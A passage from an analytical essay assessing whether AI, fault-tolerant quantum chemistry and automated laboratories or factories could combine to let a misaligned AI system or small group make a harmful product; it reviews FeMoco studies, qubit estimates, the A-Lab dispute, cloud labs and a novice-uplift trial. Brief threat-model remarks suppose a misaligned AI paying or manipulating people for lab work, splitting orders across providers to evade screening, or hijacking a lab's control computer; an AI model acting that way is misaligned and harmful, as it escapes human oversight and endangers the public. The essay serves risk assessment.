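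All this assumes that the molecule starts in the state whose energy the user wants, usually the one with the lowest energy, known as the ground state. In practice the user has to prepare an approximation |ψ⟩, which is a superposition of the ground state |ψ₀⟩ and states of higher energy. Phase estimation then returns the ground-state energy with probability

*p*₀ = |⟨ψ₀|ψ⟩|².

On average, the user needs two runs if *p*₀ is one half and about ten million if it is one in ten million.

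The second figure is realistic. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculated that the best single arrangement of electrons had a probability of about 10⁻⁷ in FeMoco. Across a series of iron-sulphur clusters, the probability fell exponentially as the number of metal atoms rose from two to eight. A more elaborate starting state gave higher probabilities, but they showed the same decline.

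They also tried starting from an easier problem and gradually changing it into the real one. If the change is slow enough, the quantum computer stays in the ground state throughout. In a small model of a two-iron cluster, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting problem. To make this step faster than phase estimation, they had to choose a starting problem that was already nearly the whole problem, with the interactions among 20 of the model's 24 qubits included.

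### The missing evidence for an exponential speedup

Lee and colleagues used these results to question the common claim that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in chemistry. The claim rests on the fact that the time phase estimation takes grows only polynomially with the size of the molecule, while exact classical calculation takes exponential time. They objected that this comparison leaves out the starting state that phase estimation needs and the approximate methods that classical computers can use. An exponential advantage requires molecules for which a good starting state is easy to find but a good classical answer is not. Whatever structure makes the starting state easy to find may also make the classical answer easy to find.

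Their classical calculations supported the same conclusion. For chains of carbon and hydrogen atoms, the running time of a version of the coupled cluster method grew roughly in proportion to the chain's length, while the error per carbon atom stayed constant. One arrangement of electrons also dominates in many biological molecules, and chemists have applied the same approach to fragments of proteins. This weakens Schiffer's pandemic scenario in particular, because much of the difficulty of predicting biology comes from the size and movement of the molecules. The intricate electron behaviour that a quantum computer handles best is less common in biology.

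Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry in general. They did not claim to have disproved one, and they allowed for exceptional molecules and for smaller speedups that might still be useful. Several of them worked on quantum computing at Google and Amazon, so hostility to the field is unlikely to explain their conclusion.

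### FeMoco on ordinary computers

FeMoco looked like one of the exceptions. Earlier DMRG calculations on the 76-orbital model had errors of around 63 kilocalories per mole, far too large for extrapolation to give a useful answer. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reported an estimate of the model's ground-state energy calculated on ordinary computers.

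Each iron atom behaves like a small magnet. The magnets can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns, and the remaining electrons can occupy different atoms and orbitals, which makes 78,750 starting arrangements. Each low-energy state turned out to be fairly simple, so the main difficulty was ranking the candidates. Quick calculations on all of them produced a shortlist of 840. More accurate methods cut this further, leaving only a few for the most computationally demanding calculations.

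Zhai and colleagues then estimated the lowest energy in two ways. With DMRG, they ran calculations with larger and larger tables and extended the trend to the exact limit. The final estimate was 8.76 kilocalories per mole below the lowest energy they calculated, so it depended heavily on the extrapolation. With the coupled cluster method, they could include simultaneous moves of four electrons only in reduced models of up to 54 orbitals. They extrapolated the result to the full model and estimated the effect of moves of more than four electrons by scaling up from a pair of iron atoms.

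The two estimates were −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartree, a difference of 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Since no formal theory supports the extrapolations, Zhai and colleagues also gave a more cautious range of plus or minus 1.25 kilocalories per mole, slightly wider than the target. The close agreement is good evidence because the methods have different weaknesses, but it isn't conclusive because both started from the same shortlist and could have missed the same candidate. Chan, the senior author, also led the 2022 study, so the two papers are not independent assessments of quantum chemistry.

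The classical result has changed how quantum researchers describe the problem. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical result has no formal error bound, but they now treat FeMoco as a benchmark rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company, so they have no obvious reason to understate the case for quantum advantage.

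The DMRG calculations took about 2.8 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Zhai and colleagues calculated that Frontier, a US supercomputer, could in theory do the same work in under a minute. Reaching chemical accuracy with DMRG without extrapolation would take about 4 billion core-hours, or 22.9 hours on Frontier under the same ideal assumptions. They compared this with a quantum estimate of 8.6 hours. A large fault-tolerant quantum computer might therefore have a modest advantage on this problem if the user insisted on an answer without extrapolation.

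AI methods on ordinary computers are also competing. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) uses a neural network to represent FeMoco's electrons in the same 76-orbital model. The calculated energy is about 33 thousandths of a hartree above Zhai and colleagues' estimate, or about 20 times the margin for chemical accuracy. Neural networks do much better on very small molecules. In *Foundation Neural-Network Quantum States for Molecular Potential Energy Surfaces in Second Quantization* (2026), a network used five reference geometries of the nitrogen molecule to predict its energy at 36 others, and every prediction was well within chemical accuracy.

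### The price of a quantum answer

A quantum computer might still be worth using if it were cheaper or more reliable. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, compared the two approaches on seven systems, including FeMoco, smaller iron-sulphur clusters, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and ruthenium catalysts. They calculated the hourly price at which a quantum computer would break even:

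break-even price = cost of the classical calculation / hours on the quantum computer.

The comparison price was 7,000 dollars an hour, the price of reserving a present-day machine with 36 qubits. This favours quantum computing, since the calculations would need machines with millions of qubits. Classical computing was still cheaper for six of the seven systems. The highest break-even price among those six was 1,388 dollars an hour, for a ruthenium catalyst with 150 orbitals. The number of orbitals was a poor guide to difficulty. An iron-sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals had a break-even price of about 170 dollars an hour, while a ruthenium model with 100 orbitals had one of about 11 cents.

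FeMoco was the exception, with a break-even price between 721 and 12,114 dollars depending on how Koh and colleagues extrapolated their classical results. Their quantum run takes 1.38 days and would cost about 232,000 dollars at the reference price. The calculations by Zhai and colleagues would cost roughly 116,000 dollars with extrapolation and 168 million dollars without it, at Koh and colleagues' classical price of about 4 cents per core-hour. Whether the quantum computer is cheaper therefore depends almost entirely on how far one trusts the extrapolation.

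Koh and colleagues also found that some published energies for the drug-metabolising enzyme, calculated with the classical method DMRG, were too high by as much as 20 times the margin for chemical accuracy, although the calculations had appeared to settle on a final value. Phase estimation lets the user set the allowed error in advance, but its starting state usually comes from a classical calculation. If that calculation has settled on the wrong state, the starting state would be very poor. In one case, a starting state from the mistaken calculation had an overlap with the reference ground state more than ten orders of magnitude smaller than one from the correct calculation.

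For FeMoco, at least, the starting state now looks like less of a problem than it did in 2022. Zhai and colleagues let electrons of opposite spin occupy differently shaped orbitals and found a simple state whose overlap with their best DMRG result was 0.4468, so a few runs might be enough. The same insight made their classical calculation possible, as one would expect from Lee and colleagues' argument.

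A high price would not rule out the combined scenario, because a government or a well-funded AI system could pay far more than a chemical company. The second premise requires a problem that matters to the design and that no other method can solve, and it is no longer clear that FeMoco is one. The best remaining candidates are probably other molecules with several interacting metal atoms, and simulations of how electrons move over time, which Koh and colleagues suggest as a more promising direction. Neither is obviously connected to a harmful product.

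### How large a machine?

Even where quantum simulation would be useful, it needs far better hardware than exists. The estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate | Problem | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroell and colleagues | FeMoco, 54 orbitals | Cat qubits | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Cat qubits | 7,462 | 3.32 days |
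| Kanasugi and colleagues | Other molecules, 20 to 50 orbitals | Partial error correction | About 100,000 | Days to weeks |
| Koh and colleagues | FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Trapped ions | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.38 days |

The smallest and largest figures for the 76-orbital model differ by a factor of 800 to 2,100, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about the hardware. A qubit can suffer a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which changes the sign between them, and most error-correcting codes must guard against both. A cat qubit stores information in a superconducting circuit in a way that makes bit flips extremely rare, so it can use a much simpler code that corrects only phase flips. Kroell and colleagues estimate that a conventional design would need 15 to 39 times as many qubits to run as fast as their best one.

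Their main estimates require a bit-flip rate of about 10⁻¹⁶, low enough that bit flips can be ignored. With an extra layer of protection, a rate of 10⁻¹¹ would be enough, but the smaller FeMoco model would then need about 12,000 qubits. The running times are for a single run of phase estimation, and a poor starting state would multiply them by requiring more runs. Kanasugi and colleagues also assume that a suitable starting state is available, and conclude that their design cannot handle molecules with more than about 50 orbitals.

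Xue, Covey and Otten (2025), in *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors*, write that useful chemistry is usually estimated to need 1 to 10 million qubits. They expect present methods to lead to machines with 10,000 to 100,000 qubits, and say that many kinds of hardware would need a new approach to pass a million, probably linking smaller modules. The links would be slow, but simulations of a chain of hydrogen molecules in the paper showed that links up to about 35 times slower than operations inside a module need not delay the calculation if the parts of the molecule in different modules are only weakly entangled. If they are strongly entangled, every delay in the links adds to the running time.

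### The machines of 2026

Even by the most optimistic estimate, simulating the 76-orbital model would need 76 times as many physical qubits as the 98 on Quantinuum's Helios, and they would be a different kind of qubit. Helios's rate of about five errors per million rounds of checking was still a large advance. Live Science reports that Google's Willow chip had about 772 in comparable tests.

By a rough calculation, Kroell and colleagues' version of the 76-orbital calculation needs an error rate about five million times lower than on Helios. It uses about 7 billion Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that are among the most demanding in a fault-tolerant machine. At least 152 logical qubits have to remain free of errors during each one, which gives about 10¹² opportunities for an error, so the error rate at each opportunity should be below roughly one in 10¹². Lavasani and colleagues found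 that each increase of two in the code distance reduced errors about twelvefold. Nobody has shown that this trend continues to distance 21, but if it does, that distance would be enough and would take 661 physical qubits per logical qubit. Storing the 152 logical qubits would then require about 100,000 physical qubits, not counting any working space.

Storing quantum information is also easier than calculating with it. Lavasani and colleagues ran operations between two logical qubits at distance 5, with about 7 errors per 100,000 operations. These were Clifford gates, a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, so they cannot give a quantum advantage on their own. In December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced a small fault-tolerant calculation on Helios that used a complete set of operations. In a separate accuracy test, the error rate was 0.719 per cent per layer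 of logical operations, or roughly one error every 140 layers.

News reports have cited larger numbers of logical qubits, but these do not all mean the same thing. In July, IBM (2026) announced with the University of Chicago that it had run a calculation with 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, and said leading classical methods would take an infeasible amount of time. According to the technical paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the computer detected errors but did not correct them, and the researchers discarded every run with a detected error.

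The current version of their experiment encodes 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones, whereas Helios used 73 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Fewer than 4 runs in 10,000 survived. If that pattern held, about one run in 7 million would survive in a circuit twice as large, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The circuit contained 314 of the operations that make classical simulation hard, compared with billions in the FeMoco calculation. Other researchers simulated an earlier version, apparently the one with 70 logical qubits, using about 159 hours of processing time on an advanced AI chip. Martiel and colleagues then changed the circuit's layout to block that simulation method.

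Quantinuum plans to deliver Apollo, which it calls its first fully fault-tolerant quantum computer, in 2029. The company didn't give a number of qubits in its announcement, and it warned investors that it may miss the date. Quantinuum representatives told Live Science that a future machine of this type could support 100 logical qubits with about 30,000 physical ones, while a competing superconducting design would need around 900,000. A hundred logical qubits would be too few to represent the 76-orbital FeMoco model, let alone run phase estimation on it. A fault-tolerant computer in 2029 is plausible, but it might not be large enough for difficult chemistry.

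### How AI helps to build quantum computers

AI could speed up the development of that hardware. The clearest example is decoding, the step in error correction that works out which errors occurred. The checks on a logical qubit don't directly identify the faulty physical qubit. They produce a pattern of warnings that several combinations of errors could explain, and a program called a decoder has to find a likely explanation before more errors accumulate.

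Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to do this on data from a simulation of Helios, then applied them to results from the real machine. In 21,600 runs at distance 5, the networks left 37 and 29 logical errors, compared with 17 for the best conventional decoder. At distance 7, they left 3 and 5, compared with 3. The networks were slightly less accurate than that decoder but much faster, taking a few hundred microseconds per round. That is fast enough for trapped ions, although a second conventional decoder also kept up. Kroell and colleagues assume a round of only 1 microsecond, and these networks would be far too slow for that without further work.

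In its December experiment, Quantinuum ran its decoder on graphics processors, the type of chip that companies use to train AI models. Quantinuum didn't describe the decoder as AI in its announcement, but quantum engineers still benefit from the AI industry's investment in these chips. The decoder ran during the calculation, whereas Lavasani and colleagues analysed their data afterwards.

Calibration is another promising use of AI. The lasers, microwaves and electric fields that control qubits drift over time, so engineers have to keep adjusting them. They can use error-correction data to find the cause of a problem. Lavasani and colleagues noticed that certain checks failed too often in certain rounds, traced this to small inaccuracies in how Helios tracked its qubits, and fixed it in software. An AI system could look for such patterns continuously. Researchers are already studying reinforcement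 learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for this. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper on using it to control error correction.

AI could also help to design codes and algorithms, because a computer can test many proposals without building anything. Martiel and colleagues used an automated search, which may not have involved AI, to find efficient error checks for their circuit. Kanasugi and colleagues reduced the computing resources their calculations needed about tenfold by rewriting the equations in an equivalent form, and an AI that is good at mathematics might find similar improvements. Claude's discovery of a quantum algorithm for attacking lattices suggests that this is realistic.

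Lavasani and colleagues estimate that operations between pairs of qubits account for 43 per cent of Helios's error budget. Errors in idle qubits, mostly from moving the ions, account for another 36 per cent. Better software can compensate for some of these errors, but reducing them at the source takes better devices, which people have to build and test.

AI is also improving the classical methods that quantum computers have to beat. A system capable enough to speed up quantum engineering would probably also find better approximations for ordinary computers, which it could use immediately. If the first premise is true, the second might therefore be less likely, even though a useful quantum computer would arrive sooner.

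### From an energy to a design

The third premise requires a quantum computer's result to lead to a working product. Even an exact energy for a molecule that no other method could handle would be far from enough to design one. Zhai and colleagues call FeMoco's ground-state energy "only the starting point" for understanding how nitrogenase makes ammonia. Chemists would also need the energies of the shapes the molecule passes through during the reaction, and the barriers between them.

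The model also leaves out many of the real molecule's orbitals, treats its atoms as stationary, and replaces most of the surrounding protein with a uniform background. Zhai and colleagues therefore studied a larger model with 404 orbitals, using a less accurate method. The lowest states were only about 1.6 kilocalories per mole apart in energy, and the method's error could be about 5, so it could put them in the wrong order. The researchers think a real sample contains a mixture of several states at room temperature, which an exact solution of the smaller model would not have confirmed or ruled out.

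A simulation predicts the properties of a given molecule, so finding a molecule with a desired property also requires a person or an AI system to propose candidates for the quantum computer to assess. At 3.32 days per energy, a machine like the one Kroell and colleagues describe could calculate about 110 energies a year for molecules as difficult as FeMoco. One reaction can require dozens of energies, so a year's work might cover only a few candidates.

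A good candidate may still be very hard to make. The energies of the ingredients and the product indicate whether a reaction could happen in principle, but not how to carry it out. Unwanted reactions compete at every step, and their speeds depend on the solvent, the temperature and small impurities. Losses also multiply. If each of ten steps turns 80 per cent of the material into the intended product, only about 11 per cent remains at the end.

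How long a substance lasts also depends on the energy barriers to the reactions that would destroy it. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite under everyday conditions, so comparing energies alone suggests that it should turn into graphite, but the barrier is so high that the change is too slow to notice. Conversely, many substances that look stable in a calculation break down in air, water or sunlight. To predict how long a substance will last, a chemist has to know which of many possible reactions will destroy it first, and simulate that one.

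How a molecule or material behaves in use depends on even larger systems. A medicine has to reach the right part of the body and stay there long enough without doing too much damage elsewhere. A new alloy may fail because of microscopic cracks that no calculation on a few dozen atoms would include. Problems with purity, heat and cost may appear only when someone tries to make a large quantity. A quantum computer could make some of the numbers in these predictions more accurate, but most of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

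Classical AI models already address some of these questions by learning from measurements and earlier calculations, so they can estimate a property such as solubility without solving the equations for every electron. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, a problem that direct simulation had not solved in general. Such models are usually less reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data, and even a correct shape or energy doesn't guarantee that a product will work.

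Quantum simulation might contribute most by supplying training data for these models. Zhai and colleagues propose combining accurate calculations with machine learning to study the whole nitrogenase reaction, and they expect classical methods to provide the data. A quantum computer could provide the data for molecules on which classical methods disagree. The AI model would then generalise from a few very accurate results, which would make better use of a slow quantum computer than having it assess candidates one at a time.

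An approximate prediction is often enough to decide what to try next, because an experiment can correct it. Extra accuracy is most valuable when experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. If robots could make and test hundreds of candidates cheaply, the results would provide much of the missing information and leave less for a quantum computer to add.

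## What automated laboratories and factories can do without people

Robots in some research laboratories already make and test hundreds of samples with little human help. For the fourth premise to hold, machines would also have to produce a useful quantity without skilled help and without anyone noticing. How close existing machines come to this depends on the kind of equipment.

### 3D printers and machine tools

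Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers both work from a digital file, but a printer builds the shape up, while a machine tool cuts it out of a block, usually of metal. Either can run overnight, but a person has to prepare it first. On a machine tool, this means clamping the block in place, fitting the cutting tools and entering the block's exact position. Afterwards somebody has to clean and measure the part. Metal parts from a printer often need heat treatment and further cutting as well. Simple printers are also poor at detecting errors. If a part comes loose halfway through, the printer may continue to release plastic for hours.

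Small 3D printers are the easiest machines to use in private, because anyone can buy one and nobody else needs to see the file. But a firm that prints or machines parts to order has staff who look at the drawing and can turn the job down.

However, a printer only gives a new shape to a material that its owner already has. In the combined scenario, the quantum computer would contribute a new molecule or material, which has to come from a chemical process. Printers and machine tools could make parts for the equipment for that process, but someone or something would still have to assemble the equipment and make it work.

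### One cycle in a self-driving laboratory

Self-driving laboratories make materials. The best-known one is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders like those in ceramics and battery electrodes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run. One of the lab's targets was a harmless calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉.

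The cycle begins when a program trained on published papers looks for known materials similar to the target and proposes up to five sets of ingredients, much as a chemist would. A second program chooses the temperature. Robots at the first station then weigh and mix the powders and put them in a small heat-resistant pot. A robotic arm places the pot in one of four furnaces, which holds it at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the pot cools, another arm takes it to a third station, where machines grind the product and measure it with X-rays.

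The regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern. The A-Lab's software compares the measured pattern with patterns it has calculated for the target and other compounds, and estimates how much of each the sample contains. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the software counts the attempt as a success. Otherwise it plans another.

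For the calcium iron phosphate, the ingredients had first formed an iron phosphate and a calcium phosphate. These were so stable that turning them into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, and reactions that release so little energy tend to be very slow. The software found a route through a different intermediate compound, which could release 77 millielectronvolts per atom by reacting with calcium oxide to form the target. The new route raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

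The software took reaction energies from a database of values that researchers had calculated on ordinary computers. These values were approximate, but accurate enough for the software to choose a better route. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues attributed 13 of the failures to experimental problems, such as slow reactions or ingredients that evaporated, and only three to errors in the calculations. For at least two of those three, a more accurate calculation would probably have shown that the target was not stable. A quantum computer might therefore have saved the A-Lab some attempts, but it would have done little to prevent most of the failures.

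The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. Before the run, Berkeley Lab had said in *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) that the equipment could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. At 21 recipes a day, the A-Lab would reach that ratio only if a human completed fewer than one every two days.

The A-Lab also could not do some things that chemists do routinely. When a reaction is too slow, a chemist may grind the half-finished product again and heat it at a higher temperature. The A-Lab's planning software did not have this option, so the researchers did it by hand and made two more of the targets.

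### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

The original paper claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, or 43 counting two that the researchers finished by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They were impressed that robots could carry out the whole cycle, but thought the software had misidentified most of the products. The few it had identified correctly were already known, although three of these were published only after the snapshot of known materials used for the predictions.

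Much of the dispute concerns disorder. If potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, the two elements are distributed at random over the same positions in the crystal. Computer models normally give each element its own positions because modelling randomness takes a lot of computation. A model may therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when the real substance is a disordered one that chemists have known for years. The two can have almost the same X-ray pattern, particularly if their elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues thought this probably explained two thirds of the claimed successes.

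They also objected that the software looked only for evidence that the target was present, whereas a careful chemist would also ask whether a mixture of known compounds could explain the pattern equally well. They thought automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in their *Author Correction* (*Nature*, 2026). They wrote that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. They checked the remaining 40 successes by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent.

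The corrected paper still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so both groups could agree about what a sample contained and still disagree about whether it was the material the A-Lab had set out to make.

In the combined scenario, a misidentified product would be worse for someone with a harmful aim than one that isn't new, because every later step would start from the wrong substance. Even a genuine success could be nearly half impurities, and many of the A-Lab's samples did contain large amounts of by-products. Specialists found the errors by re-examining the data months or years later. A project with few people would have to do without such specialists or build equally good checks into the software.

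### Self-driving laboratories since the A-Lab

More recent systems have run much longer series of experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, describes one called Rainbow, in which four robotic modules carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that give off light. The software adjusted the recipes to make the crystals brighter and their colour purer at six target colours. Rainbow then made the crystals in batches 30 times larger, a step towards production that the A-Lab did not take.

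This is an impressive result on a problem that suits robots very well. The reactions take place in liquid, which is easier to handle than powder, and an instrument can quickly measure the light from each sample. The software receives a clear score after every experiment, so it can improve steadily. Many properties that matter in a finished product, such as whether it will survive a year in storage, take longer to measure.

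Biology laboratories are automating too. *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, describes a robotic platform for studying microbes that began work in January 2026. The platform prepares samples, moves them between stations and times each stage. PNNL distinguishes this automation from autonomy, in which AI agents would run the whole cycle without human intervention.

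The laboratory intends to go much further. Bob Runkle, who directs its robotics centre, predicted in an August 2026 PNNL release that "autonomy will touch every experiment in five years". The prediction is less radical than it sounds, because an experiment with one automated instrument might meet that description. Runkle wants people to keep choosing the research questions, and the laboratory is building in checkpoints where a scientist must confirm an AI agent's actions or conclusions before the work continues. The checkpoints are meant to make the science trustworthy, but they would also give the scientist a chance to notice a harmful experiment.

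Repairs still depend on people. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, some repairs can now be done remotely. A person with a laptop can restart a program or steer an arm back into position, and an AI agent could probably learn to do the same. Neither can remotely replace a broken gripper or mop up a spill.

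### Laboratories for rent

An AI system could have experiments done without owning a laboratory. Some companies run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, a service often called a cloud laboratory. The company's robots do most of the handling, its employees stock the shelves and maintain the machines, and the customer receives data. Schiffer thought that a misaligned AI would have to pay or manipulate people to do laboratory work, and a cloud laboratory makes it easier to pay them.

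AI models have already worked in this way, with permission. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 small reactions on Ginkgo's robots over six rounds. It reduced the cost of making one harmless fluorescent protein by 40 per cent. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents, and success with one protein does not show that the method would work for others. GPT-5 was about six months old at the time. Later models may well plan experiments better, but they will still need people to stock the laboratory.

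*Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to Ginkgo's autonomous laboratory, where robots have replaced the usual benches. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, told Riddle that AI had fundamentally changed how she does science and that she was surprised when she first saw a laboratory notebook entry written by a model. The scientists say they want to hand over their most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

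Public laboratories are opening similar equipment to outsiders. Stiffler (2026), in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*, reports that PNNL has begun building a centre for the automated study of microbes, where researchers will be able to use the tools for free.

Rented laboratories are therefore the most convenient kind for an AI system and among the hardest to use secretly. The operator has the full instructions, knows which materials are in stock, and can refuse an order if its staff or software can identify the order's purpose. A customer might hide that purpose by dividing a project among several providers, which screening may or may not catch. Dividing the project would also add work, because someone would have to collect and combine the results and any physical samples.

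Someone who hacked the laboratory would not need to place an order. To guard against this, the A-Lab's designers put its robots and furnaces on a local network with no internet connection. Only the control computer can reach both that network and the internet. An intruder who took over that computer could presumably run the machines, but only to do what they were built to do, with the powders that people had loaded.

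### Factories that run without staff

Making a tonne of something is very different from making a few grams. Factories can produce the larger quantity, and some have long operated with almost nobody inside. Press accounts from the 2000s and 2010s describe a Philips factory in the Netherlands where 128 robots made electric razors and nine people checked the results. They also describe production lines at FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, that could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Engineers call this "lights-out" manufacturing because robots can work in the dark.

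Lights-out factories depend on predictability. Before production starts, engineers arrange for every part to arrive in the same position, design grippers to fit it and test the line until it seldom jams. Changing to a different product means doing much of this again. A lights-out razor factory therefore needs very little labour per razor but a great deal of skilled labour to set up. The combined scenario involves a new product, so it would need this setup work, which is the hardest part to automate.

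Rare faults also add up across many machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine performs one operation a minute and needs a person to clear a fault once in every 1,000 operations. On average it will run for about 17 hours before it stops, long enough to leave it unattended overnight. A line of 100 such machines will have a stoppage every 10 minutes on average. To run for a month without human help, the line would need fewer than one fault in about 4.3 million operations, or robots that could clear the faults.

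More flexible robots might reduce the preparation. Figure, a US company that makes humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 on an 11-month trial at a BMW car factory in South Carolina. Its robots placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding over about 1,250 hours, an average of one every 50 seconds. The company aimed to place over 99 per cent of the parts correctly in each shift. At 99 per cent, a part would go in wrongly about every 83 minutes. These are the company's own figures. Newer robots may do better, but this trial covered a single task in a factory full of people who supplied the parts and could step in.

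A factory also has many more witnesses than a laboratory. Besides its own employees, suppliers know what it buys, maintenance firms see the machines, and in many industries inspectors have a right to enter. A state that controlled the factory could make all of them keep quiet, as states have done with weapons programmes. It could also employ skilled workers, so it would need automation less. The fourth premise matters most for a small group or an AI system acting alone, and those are the least likely to control a suitable factory. That might change if automated factories could build others.

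### How much hands-on skill can an AI model supply?

Where robots cannot do the work, a project needs people with practical skill, or an AI system that can guide people who lack it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested such guidance in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked on biology tasks without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

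Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an additional analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques.

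So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

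The trial also cannot show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help novices, or how much any model would help an experienced scientist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, or of the effect of AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. A robot does not need to practise handling equipment steadily, so it might avoid some of the difficulties that participants could not overcome. But someone would still have to provide it with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, as the trial did for its participants.

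### The Genesis Mission

The US government is bringing most of the scenario's technologies together for legitimate research. The Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories run the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The White House order that created it gave the department 240 days to review which federal facilities had robotic laboratories and production equipment capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing".

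According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the mission's central computing platform will connect supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific data. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the programme. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists some of them, including autonomous laboratories, advanced manufacturing, materials with predictable properties, and the use of AI to discover quantum algorithms. PNNL's microbe platform belongs to a network of automated laboratories with ties to the mission.

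The programme has grown quickly. On 8 October 2026, the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth 159 million dollars in total, which brought the number of projects in the first year to 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). They range from fusion energy and geothermal reservoirs to enzyme design, and Harvard University leads one on error correction for quantum computers. The department uses "Super Intelligence" in the announcement where it used to write "AI", so the phrase is not evidence of how capable the systems are.

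Quantum hardware is also receiving money. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department presented the awards alongside an effort to advance fault-tolerant quantum computers. In September, it had opened a competition to speed up the first such machine. *Fast Company* described this as a $215 million push to make quantum computers scientifically useful by 2028, a year before Quantinuum plans to deliver Apollo.

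Genesis shows that a well-funded government wants to connect these technologies, for good reasons, so the combined scenario is harder to dismiss on the ground that nobody would try. However, a team working on quantum error correction and a team designing enzymes can share the mission's budget without ever using each other's results. No quantum computer can yet supply a robotic laboratory with a design that the laboratory could not have obtained elsewhere, and the doubling of productivity is still an aim. If the technologies are connected, it will be in national laboratories with many staff. That makes secret misuse by an outsider difficult, but it would not stop a government from misusing its own facilities.

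### What the fourth premise still lacks

The premise requires one project to have all of the following capabilities. Most exist somewhere, but usually for one narrow kind of product and with people nearby.

| Capability needed | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and revising experiments | Software does this for some powders, nanocrystals and proteins | Sound judgement when a result is odd or the problem is unfamiliar |
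| Carrying out the physical steps | Robots weigh, mix, heat, move and measure samples | The ability to improvise a step that nobody planned for |
| Checking the product | Automated X-ray analysis, which specialists confirmed in 36 of the A-Lab's 40 reported successes | Reliable automatic tests of identity, purity and performance |
| Making a useful quantity | Factories with almost no staff, for fixed products; a 30-fold increase in batch size at Rainbow | A way to turn a new design into a production line without engineers |
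| Obtaining materials | Software can place orders online | Delivery, unpacking and loading without people |
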